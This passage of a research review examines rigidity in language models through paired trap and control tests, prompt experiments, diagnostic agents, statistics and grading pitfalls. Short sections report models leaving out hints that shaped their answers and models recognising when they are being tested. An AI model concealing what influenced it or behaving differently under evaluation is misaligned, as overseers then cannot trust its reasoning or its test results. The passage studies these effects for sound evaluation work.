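GPT-4 may have seen too few messages with a shift of 12 to learn to decode them, which would be ignorance rather than rigidity. The first two rows are better evidence of rigidity, because the procedure is the same in both columns and only the sentence changes. A model that correctly reverses the words of a sensible sentence 97 per cent of the time can evidently carry out the procedure.

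Even there, a preference for likely text may help with the easy version as well as interfere with the hard one. A solver who has decoded half of an ordinary sentence can guess the rest. The guess is usually right, but it goes wrong when the message doesn't read like normal text. Training could create a mental set in this way without any memorised answer. Memorised text seems to have a similar effect, since in the riddle test, models that could recite a famous riddle more exactly were more likely to get its altered version wrong.

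### Does training for long reasoning weaken the habit?

Developers usually train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a problem rather than imitation of internet text. This might weaken a model's tendency to favour text that appears often in its training data.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the earlier tests on a preview version of OpenAI's o1. The model still decoded 92 per cent of messages when the answer was very likely text but only 47 per cent when it was very unlikely. But it did about equally well on the common and rare versions of five tasks, while older models had shown large gaps between the two versions on at least some of them.

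Part of the gap returned when the tasks became harder. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. When forming acronyms, o1 was 100 per cent accurate with the first letters of words and 99.9 per cent accurate with the second letters, but it used far more tokens for the second letters. It may have overcome the habit by reasoning for longer, but OpenAI hid the reasoning, so McCoy and colleagues could only count its tokens.

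Reasoning models also did better than their counterparts on mARC. The altered mathematics problems point the other way. Jang and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size from the same company:

| Altered problems | Responses counted | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, % right | QwQ-32B, % right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | All | 45.8 | 42.5 |
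| AIME | Those that passed the reading check | 59.1 | 49.2 |
| MATH500 | All | 40.9 | 34.8 |
| MATH500 | Those that passed the reading check | 56.0 | 47.6 |

The reasoning model scored lower in every row, but the margins of error are six to eight points and the ranges overlap each time. Some of the answer keys are also faulty, so the results are weak evidence that reasoning training made the model more rigid, and somewhat better evidence that it didn't help.

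Reinforcement learning could plausibly strengthen a model's existing habits. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) shows mathematically that it favours correct solutions the model was already likely to produce. The more probable a correct solution is at the start, the more likely training is to reinforce it, and the increase in its probability is proportional to its starting probability.

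As an invented example, suppose a model solves a problem by a familiar method in 30 per cent of attempts and by an unusual one in 3 per cent, and that both methods work. If training samples eight attempts, the familiar method appears at least once 94 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁸) and the unusual one 22 per cent of the time (1 − 0.97⁸). A method that doesn't appear in the sample earns no reward, and this difference in the chance of a reward pushes the unusual method out. If both methods only gained in proportion to their starting probabilities, the familiar one would stay ten times as probable as the other.

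Two studies report this narrowing in practice. *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity* (2026) examined a model trained to explore several lines of reasoning side by side. The researchers collected 1,156 sets of its parallel attempts at mathematics problems and used GPT-5-mini to judge how much the attempts in each set differed. In most sets, the attempts used the same approach in different words. *All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026) found that vision-language models reasoned more narrowly after reinforcement learning than their base models did.

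Neither comparison used altered problems, though, so they don't show whether narrower reasoning makes it harder for a model to abandon a familiar but wrong answer. It could, because a model that reasons more narrowly has fewer alternatives to consider.

Long reasoning may help a model carry out an unusual procedure but not recognise that it needs one, which could reconcile these results. An instruction to use the second letter of each word makes the unusual procedure explicit. An altered AIME problem looks like the original, so the model has to notice the change itself, and a longer chain of reasoning gives it more chances to return to the original solution.

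### A prompt that solved the car wash question

When a change to the prompt removes an error, the kind of change is a clue to the cause. A model that lacks a fact should improve when the prompt supplies it, while a model that has the fact but answers too quickly should improve when the prompt makes it state the goal first.

*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* compared these two changes on the car wash question, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a distance of 100 metres. The prompt that makes the model state the goal follows STAR (situation, task, action, result), a formula job applicants use to organise their answers. The factual prompt describes a user called Sarah, who is at home with her Honda Civic in the driveway.

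| Added to the question | Answered "drive", out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| A role as an expert adviser | 0 |
| The role and the facts about Sarah | 6 |
| The role and STAR | 17 |
| The role, STAR and the facts | 19 |
| The role, STAR, the facts and further background | 20 |

The STAR prompt contained no facts about the car, yet it helped much more than supplying those facts did. The "task" step seems to have made the difference. In all 17 correct responses, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, or something similar, while in the three wrong ones it described the task as getting the person there.

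The model evidently had the knowledge it needed. When asked in a follow-up how the car would get washed if the user was walking, it corrected at least 95 per cent of the wrong answers it had given without STAR, though that question nearly gives the answer away. Wrong answers given with STAR seemed harder to correct (the study's "recovery paradox"), but there were only four, of which the model corrected two.

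The study has no control case, so STAR may just have made "drive" more likely whatever the errand.

### The same prompt inside a longer one

Heejin Jo, who ran the study, also develops InterviewMate, a program that coaches people during job interviews. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the short STAR prompt and with InterviewMate's prompt, which is more than 60 lines long and includes the same four steps.

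With the short prompt, the model answered "drive" in all 20 trials, and in all 100 trials of a repeat. With the long prompt, it answered "drive" in none of 20 trials for one user profile and in six of 20 for another.

Jo attributes the failure to instructions that make the model answer before it reasons. An early "walk" can influence everything that follows, though in one response the model began "Short answer: Walk", worked through the four steps, noted that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving.

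The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The long prompt also casts the model as a job candidate, asks for 30 to 60 words in most answers, and includes a long list of rules about quoting figures. Jo cites two instructions, "Lead with specifics" and "Point first", as the cause, but only the first appears in the full prompt printed in the appendix. There it continues "not generalities", and it doesn't ask the model to put the conclusion first. The response that began with "walk" came from a separate manual test with different settings. A better test would have removed only "Lead with specifics" from the long prompt.

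Jo also didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so the rise from 17 out of 20 to 100 out of 100 may mean that the newer model follows STAR more reliably, or that it would have answered "drive" anyway with a short prompt.

### Twelve prompt comparisons

Li and colleagues tested similar prompts on their 100 matched pairs, which do include control cases. In separate prompts, they told the model to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, and to break the goal into the steps or resources it requires. The last of these resembles STAR's "task" step. They tried each prompt on four models and fixed the analysis in advance.

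The table shows how much each prompt changed selectivity:

| Model | Think step by step | List the conditions | Break down the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.009 | −0.019 | −0.056 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.001 | −0.044 | −0.014 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.013 | +0.027 | +0.010 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.004 | −0.010 | +0.041 |

Six of the twelve changes are negative. Even if no prompt had any effect, twelve independent tests at the usual 5 per cent level would produce at least one false positive 46 per cent of the time. After Li and colleagues corrected for this, the only result still significant was the gain of 0.041 when DeepSeek R1, already one of the most selective models, broke down the goal.

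Strong models had little room to improve on the trap cases. Claude Opus 4.6 already got all of them right, so a prompt could help it only by reducing over-application in the controls. GPT-OSS-120B had more room to improve because it missed 13 per cent of the traps, but its selectivity still fell when it broke down the goal.

Without the controls, the prompt would have seemed harmless for GPT-5.4. Listing the conditions left the model's accuracy on the trap cases almost unchanged, but the model gave the exceptional answer in about five more of every hundred control trials.

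A fourth prompt, which the researchers kept out of the main comparison, told the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable. DeepSeek R1 answered as if it really were unavailable. Its accuracy on the trap cases barely changed, but its over-application rose by 31 points and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53.

On the larger set of 500 prompts, listing the conditions raised the share that GPT-5.4 answered correctly all ten times from 65.8 to 74.8 per cent. Llama 4 Scout's share also rose, from 51.2 to 57.8 per cent, but its accuracy on the basic trap cases fell from 66.9 to 57.0 per cent. The whole gain came from prompts where the constraint was absent.

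GPT-5.4 improved on both kinds of prompt in that set, so its gain may be real. The two sets differ in format and grading as well as scenarios, and grading alone can greatly affect scores. In a separate check, Li and colleagues gave an automated grader the constraint from the trap case while it graded answers to the controls, and it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong.

An instruction to look for hidden conditions applies to every question, including those that have none. A solver needs to tell which questions have them, and practice may teach this better than an instruction. Fascendini and colleagues describe a study by Chu and colleagues in which children aged three to seven gradually learned to distinguish riddles that need an inventive answer from plain questions that don't.

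### A system that checks the evidence

In the MedEinst study, Chen and colleagues went further than a prompt and built a system, ECR-Agent, around the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. It diagnoses a patient in five steps:

1. The model lists five possible diagnoses. Separately, it summarises the patient's findings without reference to any diagnosis and marks each one as present, absent or not mentioned.
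2. The system links the findings to each possible diagnosis, using stored notes on how each disease usually looks.
3. It searches medical databases for findings that would distinguish the diagnoses, and marks whether the patient's findings match or conflict with them.
4. It asks what else each diagnosis would lead a doctor to expect. If an expected finding is missing, it reads the case again, and if it still can't find it, the diagnosis loses points.
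5. It scores the diagnoses, looks up similar past cases, and has a model choose the final answer.

The score for each diagnosis is:

score = a × matches − b × conflicts − c × missing findings

where a, b and c are fixed weights.

The separate summary in step 1 is meant to stop the model from missing the deciding detail, and the search in step 3 is meant to stop the model from giving that detail too little weight. Step 4 should make the detail harder to explain away.

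The system also learns from practice cases. When it gets one wrong, GPT-5 gives it feedback for up to three rounds. If the system reaches the right diagnosis, it stores the reasoning and updates its notes on the disease.

Chen and colleagues tested the model alone, then with the five-step check, and then with the practice cases as well. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

| Version | Controls right, % | Both right, % | Trap rate, % | Switched to right diagnosis, % of controls right | Kept old diagnosis, % of all pairs |
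|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B alone | 40.25 | 11.86 | 43.46 | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| With the check | 55.49 | 19.94 | 38.32 | 35.9 | 21.3 |
| With the check and practice cases | 69.49 | 24.21 | 33.75 | 34.8 | 23.5 |

The trap rate fell at each stage, and the system got both patients right twice as often as the model alone. But the two stages seem to have worked differently. With the check, the model switched to the right diagnosis more often after getting the control right, as a fix for rigidity should ensure. The practice cases didn't increase that share. They lowered the trap rate because the system more often named a third disease, which was also wrong.

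The last column rises because the system solved more controls at each stage, so it had more chances to keep the old diagnosis. Most of the improvement is therefore in diagnosis generally, with a smaller gain in flexibility.

The practice cases also gave the system an advantage over the other models in the study, which had none. The 853 cases came from a different part of the same collection of computer-generated patients as the test. The system could learn which findings separate one disease from another in that collection, and this knowledge might not carry over to real patients. A fairer comparison would give GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same cases to consult.

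### Right for a doubtful reason

The check can reach the expected answer by faulty reasoning, as in the published record for the young smoker with chest pain. The system changed its diagnosis from a collapsed lung to a pulmonary embolism because he had once had a deep vein thrombosis. It recorded the earlier clot as ruling out a collapsed lung, but a past clot doesn't rule one out.

It also counted the lack of a scan showing a collapsed lung against that diagnosis, but took no points off the embolism, which no scan showed either. On the evidence listed, with every weight set to 1 and "ruling out" counted as a conflict, the embolism scores 4 and the collapsed lung scores 2 − 1 − 1 = 0.

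More generally, the formula counts findings without measuring how strongly each one favours a diagnosis, so a finding 500 times as likely under the rare disease counts the same as one that is twice as likely. It also leaves out base rates. The model that makes the final choice can take both into account, but the score doesn't help it do so.

ECR-Agent also brings back the fixed list, because it compares only the five diagnoses from the first step. If the right one isn't among them, the system will choose a wrong one.

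### Asking a person when the answers disagree

An easier safeguard is to ask the model the same question several times and refer it to a person if the answers differ. This catches errors that appear in only some of the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "drive" in six of 20 trials when given the facts about Sarah's car. At that rate, a set of five answers would include a disagreement about 83 per cent of the time.

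Without any added prompt, the same model answered "walk" in all 20 trials, so comparing its answers would not have revealed the mistake. The main difficulty with this method is that a rigid solver makes the same mistake each time, and its consistency looks like confidence.

In Li and colleagues' control trials, Claude Opus 4.6 answered each of 100 scenarios seven times and got 18 per cent of the answers wrong. If those errors had fallen at random, the model would have got most of its answers wrong in only about two scenarios. Instead, it did so in 19. Nearly all the errors came from the same few scenarios, so taking a majority vote wouldn't have corrected them.

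Having several copies of a model discuss a case has the same limitation. Chen and colleagues tested two such systems, MDAgent and DyLAN, both built on Qwen3-32B. MDAgent got both patients right in 10.3 per cent of pairs and DyLAN in 8.1 per cent, compared with 11.9 per cent for the model on its own. Chen and colleagues suggest that discussion helps when errors are independent, but that copies with the same habits tend to agree on a wrong answer. Models from different companies might disagree more often, though they learn from much of the same text.

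Agreement among a model's answers is also the wrong signal when the familiar answer is only probably right. In the example where the familiar disease leads by 2.5 to 1, a model that weighs the evidence perfectly will name that disease every time, even though the patient has a 29 per cent chance of having the other one. If the other disease is dangerous and a test for it is cheap, a doctor should order the test. To prompt that decision, the model has to report how likely the other disease is, as well as the most likely diagnosis.

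## Which experiments would detect rigidity?

To show that a model is rigid, researchers have to rule out everything else that could produce the same wrong answer, and each study so far has left at least one rival explanation open. A stronger experiment would combine eight steps:

| Step | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| Check the needed knowledge without the familiar cue | The model doesn't know enough |
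| Make a minimal edit that reverses the right answer | The two cases differ in topic, length or difficulty |
| Make an irrelevant edit of the same length | Any change to the text would have altered the answer |
| Score both cases in each pair | The model favours one answer whatever the case |
| Vary the strength of the familiar cue | The error has nothing to do with the cue |
| Change the order of the cases | Earlier cases in the conversation caused an error that seems to come from training, or the reverse |
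| Use fresh items | The model has already seen the questions and answers |
| Give people the same items | The question is unclear or the official answer is wrong |

### Building the pairs

The knowledge check should resemble the real task. A researcher could test whether a model knows that one person can't carry a couch home by asking it whether to walk or drive to collect one, without mentioning how near the shop is. Repeating the question in separate conversations would show whether the model knows this reliably. MedEinst's check is only partial, because a model that recognises a collapsed lung in the control case may still not know what an earlier clot implies.

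Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) design the questions in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* to keep the required knowledge constant. Each question describes a situation and a tool, and asks whether using the tool would be wise. A humidifier suits a very dry room but not a dangerously wet one, and the reverse is true of an industrial dehumidifier. All four combinations depend on what the devices do and what the room needs, so a model that knows these facts still has to notice whether the room is dry or wet.

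The edit that reverses the answer should be as small as possible. One of Li and colleagues' pairs changes only "couch" to "lamp", which reverses the answer because a lamp, unlike a couch, is light enough to carry. Few pairs are this close unless researchers design them to be. When Li and colleagues checked 100 pairs from their larger, earlier set, only four were similar enough in length and wording.

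The edit also has to make the other answer clearly right. Li and colleagues dropped one scenario because household bleach can treat a swimming pool, and another because many jewellers replace watch batteries. A "wrong" answer to either might have reflected knowledge the question writer lacked, rather than rigidity.

An irrelevant edit shows whether the content of a change matters. In Li and colleagues' test, irrelevant clauses such as "the couch has a light gray fabric cover" made almost no difference. If they had helped as much as stating that the couch was too heavy to carry, the models might have been responding to the extra attention on the couch.

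### Three invented models

The following example is invented. Models A, B and C each answer 200 pairs once, and each gets 180 of the 200 trap cases right. A takes account of the deciding detail. B gives the exceptional answer out of habit. C guesses. (A model that gave the exceptional answer without fail would get every trap right, and a fair coin would get only half of them right. To make the scores equal, B makes a few exceptions and C tosses a coin that lands on the exceptional answer 90 per cent of the time.)

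| | A: discriminates | B: habit | C: guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cases right | 160 | 2 | 18 |
| Exceptional answer to both | 20 | 178 | 162 |
| Usual answer to both | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Both cases wrong | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| Trap cases right, % | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Control cases right, % | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Selectivity | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.74 to 0.86 | −0.02 to 0.02 | −0.06 to 0.06 |

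Selectivity, the rate of exceptional answers in trap cases minus the rate in control cases, separates model A from the other two. Accuracy on the trap cases can't distinguish the three models.

To calculate the confidence interval, give a pair 1 point if the model gets both cases right, −1 if it gets both wrong, and 0 if it gives the same answer twice. Selectivity S is the average of these points. With n pairs, its standard error is:

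standard error = √((share of pairs with two different answers − S²) / n)

For A, the standard error is √((0.80 − 0.64) / 200) = 0.028. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.055, on either side of 0.80. It is far from B's and C's intervals, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

B and C have the same selectivity, but C gets both answers wrong in 18 pairs, while B does so in two. Repeating the test would also distinguish them, since C would change its answer to a case 18 per cent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), while B would rarely do so.

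Researchers should compare individual answers, because taking a majority over several runs can hide guessing. Li and colleagues took each model's most frequent answer out of seven and found only one pair with both answers wrong among the 1,000 in their main test. But if C answered every case seven times, its most frequent answer would nearly always be the exceptional one, so it would look just like B.

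### Telling cases apart and leaning towards an answer

Selectivity also depends partly on how readily a model gives the exceptional answer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, measures this tendency separately. It uses the same two rates as selectivity, p_A for the trap cases and p_R for the controls:

d′ = z(p_A) − z(p_R)

c = −½ × (z(p_A) + z(p_R))

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent about 1 and 98 per cent about 2. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the model distinguishes the two kinds of case. The criterion, c, is negative if the model is biased towards the exceptional answer and positive if it is biased towards the usual one.

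Suppose one model gives the exceptional answer in 84 per cent of trap cases and 16 per cent of controls, and another gives it in 98 per cent of trap cases and 50 per cent of controls. The first has a selectivity of 0.68 and the second 0.48, but d′ is about 2 for both. They distinguish trap cases from controls about equally well, but the second has a lower threshold for giving the exceptional answer.

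The formulas give infinite values if a rate is exactly 0 or 100 per cent. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, so 200 out of 200 becomes 200.5 out of 201.

Dong and colleagues report a test of whether models call a software tool at the right times. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. But Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have. A prompt that encouraged both models to call the tool would probably improve Gemma's results and worsen Phi's.

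This is a reason to doubt prompts that seem to fix rigidity. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the same two measures to refusals of unsafe requests. It reports that changing the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) had more effect on how readily models refused than on how well they told unsafe requests from safe ones.

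A model may also tend to answer with a particular word. Dong and colleagues reversed some of their questions, asking for example "Is using the tool a mistake?", so that "no" meant the tool was a good idea. Of 16 models, four had seemed reluctant to act mainly because they tended to answer "no". The other 12 remained reluctant after the researchers allowed for this tendency. In a test with lettered options, varying which letter is correct serves the same purpose.

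### Cues, order and fresh items

If the familiar cue causes errors, weakening it should reduce them. But researchers have to vary the cue in the control cases too. In the version of Li and colleagues' car wash question with the weakest cue, the car wash is about two miles away. Many people would drive that far to collect a gift card, so answering "drive" no longer shows that the model considered where the car needs to be. Li and colleagues avoid this problem when they compare car wash trips with coffee trips over the same distances.

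Experiments should also vary the strength of the deciding detail. Dong and colleagues scored each action by how much closer it would bring a situation to normal. Models were no more likely to approve an action that helped a lot than one that helped a little. If this holds in medicine, it would support the idea that models on MedEinst misjudge how much weight to give a finding.

To find out where a mental set comes from, a researcher could present the same trap case in three ways: alone in a new conversation, after ten ordinary cases with the usual answer, and after ten cases with mixed answers. An error that appears in all three probably comes from training. An error that appears only after the ten ordinary cases comes from the conversation. If the error appears after either set of ten but not alone, the length of the conversation may be the cause. Giving the model feedback after the trap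 case and continuing with more cases would show whether it recovers, as in the card-sorting test.

New test items prevent a model from recalling the answer. Li and colleagues recorded a digital fingerprint of their items before giving them to any model, so that anyone could check for later changes. This also stops researchers from quietly dropping items that a favoured model gets wrong. But developers can train their models on a test once it is public, so each round of testing needs new items. Dong and colleagues' method makes these easy to produce, because a rule calculates the right answer from the properties of the tool and the situation.

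Finally, people who did not help select the items should answer them under the same conditions. If they also miss a trap, the question may fairly test a weakness that people share with models, or it may be unclear. Asking them to explain their answers would help show which.

### Did the model notice the detail?

A wrong answer doesn't show whether a model missed the deciding detail or noticed it and gave the familiar answer anyway. To find out, a researcher could present the same case in a new conversation and ask for a list of unusual findings instead of a diagnosis. The conversation has to be new because the model can infer from the request that something may be odd.

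In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with 654 pictures, each paired with a request that didn't fit it, such as an instruction to put away "the computer" when there were several on the desk. OpenAI's o3 dealt with the problem in 31 per cent of its responses. When the researchers asked about the problem directly, for example whether the object was in the picture, o3 was right 83 per cent of the time.

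This suggests that o3 can often recognise a problem that it doesn't look for unprompted. But every picture had a problem, so a model that always reported one would have scored 100 per cent on the direct questions. The test also needs ordinary pictures, particularly because pointed questions can cause false alarms. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that prompting models to look for omissions in a chain of reasoning helped them catch more, but also caused more false alarms.

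Researchers should also give separate scores for mentioning the detail and for judging it unusual. In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), small models sometimes accurately described an error, such as an invalid checksum, but still concluded that nothing unusual had happened.

The next step is to compare the list with the reasoning the model wrote while answering the original question. If a model lists the young smoker's earlier clot when asked but never mentions it while diagnosing him, a prompt to check for unusual findings might help. If it mentions the clot both times and still diagnoses a collapsed lung, it has probably explained the clot away or given it too little weight.

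An experiment that checks only final answers can underestimate how often a model notices a problem. Yan and colleagues had models write their reasoning and their answer in separate sections. GPT-4o identified the problem in 40.9 per cent of its reasoning sections but only 17.7 per cent of its answers. The researchers take this as a sign that the model suppresses what it knows to comply. The model may instead have left the problem out of the answer because the reasoning section already stated it.

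### Can researchers trust the written reasoning?

A model's written reasoning can omit something that affected its answer. Researchers often test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a claim that a professor favours option B. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models frequently followed a hint without mentioning it. It also cites evidence that models can keep producing reasoning long after settling on an answer.

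How often models appear to omit a hint depends on whether researchers check their reasoning or their answers. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a keyword search found that open-weight models acknowledged the hint in 87.5 per cent of the reasoning they wrote before answering, but in only 28.6 per cent of their answers. The same paper cites an Anthropic study in which reasoning models disclosed some kinds of hint as little as 25 per cent of the time.

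The opposite mistake is to assume that a detail mattered because the model mentioned it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model may bring up a hint only when checking its finished answer, so a keyword search can be misleading.

A better test is therefore to change something and see whether the answer changes. *Thought Branches* (2025) restarts a model many times from different points in its reasoning and compares the answers. For the young smoker, a researcher could restart the model just before and just after the sentence that mentions the clot. If the model diagnosed an embolism in 20 per cent of runs from the earlier point and 70 per cent from the later one, that sentence would clearly have influenced the diagnosis. If the share stayed at 20 per cent, the model would have mentioned the clot without using it.

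Researchers could also insert a sentence about the clot into reasoning that had left it out. The model might respond to the tampering instead of the sentence, but this seems a fairly small risk. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) found that models detected such changes only slightly better than chance, and only when warned to expect them.

### When one case in a hundred is atypical

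Half the cases in a paired test are traps, but atypical cases are usually much rarer in practice. Suppose 1 patient in 100 is atypical, and a model flags 90 per cent of atypical patients and 5 per cent of ordinary ones. Among 10,000 patients:

| | Patients | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Atypical | 100 | 90 |
| Ordinary | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 585 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15 per cent, are correct. In a test where half the patients were atypical, about 95 per cent of the same model's alarms would be correct (90 out of every 95), even though the model would be no better at telling the patients apart. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) attributes overlooking this difference to the base-rate fallacy, in which people ignore how common something is.

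For at least half the alarms to be right, the model could flag no more than about 0.9 per cent of ordinary patients. The over-application rates in Li and colleagues' 100 pairs were far higher, at 12 to 39 per cent. Those pairs involved everyday errands, so the rates may not carry over to medicine, but at rates that high, most alarms for a rare exception would be false.

A test with 200 pairs is also too small to estimate well what share of alarms are correct. If a model flags 10 of 200 ordinary patients, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be about 3 to 9 per cent. In a population with 1 atypical patient in 100, that range means that between 25 and 9 per cent of its alarms would be correct. Researchers therefore need many more ordinary cases than atypical ones.

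Whether 15 per cent is good enough depends on what happens after each alarm and how harmful it is to miss a patient. Six or seven alarms for every atypical patient may be acceptable if a doctor can check each one in a minute and a missed patient could die. It would be too many if each alarm led to surgery.

People also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage-search experiment in which the share of missed targets rose fourfold when targets appeared in 1 per cent of searches instead of 50 per cent. According to *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, clinicians reading breast scans missed cancers at 1 per cent prevalence that they found at 50 per cent.

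*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a study that tested seven remedies for missing rare targets. Only occasional bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find more of the rare ones, but they also raised the number of false alarms, much as some prompts do in models.

A model that works through 100 patients in one conversation might learn that atypical patients are rare, but a model that sees each patient in a new conversation can't learn this from experience. To test whether this matters, a researcher could present the same atypical patient after 99 ordinary patients in one conversation and after an even mix of ordinary and atypical patients in another. If the model misses the patient more often after the ordinary ones, then, like people, it is worse at noticing atypical cases when they have been rare.

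### Do questions that look like tricks give the test away?

A model may answer differently if a question looks like a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes an early example in which Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus found an out-of-place sentence in a retrieval task and suggested that someone had put it there "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

Models seem to distinguish tests from ordinary use even when they don't comment on it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applied a simple classifier to the internal signals of six models. For each model, the classifier rated a random test prompt as more likely to be a test than a random ordinary prompt more than 70 per cent of the time. This doesn't show that the difference in signals affects the models' answers.

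*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists multiple-choice options, stiff, formal wording, and resemblance to a well-known benchmark among the cues that can reveal to a model that it is being tested. Most tests of rigidity have at least one of these cues. Many also contain a strange detail, such as a patient with no brain.

Suspicion could raise or lower a model's test results. It might lead the model to check each detail and so do better than in everyday work. It might also lead the model to look for a trick that isn't there, as seems to happen with the altered riddles. Control cases would reveal the second effect. To detect the first, researchers have to present the same pairs both as exam questions and as part of an ordinary task, then compare the results.

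Medicine has a model for such experiments, in which researchers send actors with a prepared story to doctors' offices, and the doctors don't know which patients are actors. *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback on Care* describes a study of 400 such visits, in which some patients' circumstances contributed to their medical problems. Doctors who overlooked clues to this were more likely to order unnecessary tests and treatments, at a median extra cost of $231 per visit.

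A language model could be asked to summarise 100 patient letters for a specialist, one of which describes an atypical patient. A matching set would contain the control version of that letter instead. The request would be the same for both sets and wouldn't mention anything unusual. To avoid harming anyone, the patients should be invented, or the summaries should go only to the researchers.

The hidden detail should matter to the task but not look absurd. In *Don't blink*, 90 physicians read a radiology report containing text that didn't belong. Seventy-five per cent of those whose report included a quotation from a television show noticed it, compared with 22 per cent of those whose report included part of an eye examination. A model that spots a joke in a patient's letter might likewise miss a plausible finding that changes the diagnosis.

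### When the grader makes the mistake

Free-text answers such as these summaries are hard to mark automatically. Researchers often have another language model mark them, using a description of what the question tests. In a paired test, the marks can be badly wrong because the description may fit only one of the two cases.

When Li and colleagues told their grader, GPT-5.4, about the trap's constraint (for example, that a drive-through requires a vehicle), it marked 95 of 96 correct control answers wrong, though it still graded every trap response accurately. When they gave it only the question, the correct answer and the response, it made no mistakes on the 480 sampled responses.

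Of the 120 control responses in the sample, 24 were genuine errors, so the true rate of over-application was 20 per cent. The misinformed grader would have put it at 99 per cent. A model that had answered every trap correctly would then appear to have a selectivity of 0.01 instead of 0.80, and researchers would wrongly conclude that the model was ignoring the deciding detail, which it usually took into account.

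*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) suggests why a capable grader can fail so completely. It found that small models marked exam answers about as well as expensive ones if they had a rubric (instructions for awarding points), and that nearly all the benefit came from the official answer. A stronger grader is therefore unlikely to make up for a description that doesn't apply to the case.

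Graders can also be too lenient. In two examples in *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a model identified the main error in a student's solution but still gave the solution too high a mark. In a test of rigidity, a lenient grader might accept a response that mentions an earlier clot but still diagnoses a collapsed lung.

Grading errors that consistently favor one result are worse than random ones because a larger sample doesn't remove them. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that a program that accepted only exact matches rejected 48 of 115 correct answers but accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. If atypical cases have longer or less standard answers than ordinary ones, such a program would reject more of their correct answers and make a flexible model look rigid.

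Where possible, researchers should ask the model to choose between fixed options and use a simple program to read its choice. For free text, each case needs its own rubric, and the grader shouldn't know whether it is marking a trap or a control. People should then check samples of both traps and controls. In Li and colleagues' larger set, two human markers agreed with the automated grader on only 75 and 87 per cent of the controls, compared with 89 to 97 per cent of the other responses. Checking only the traps would have made the grader look more reliable than it was.
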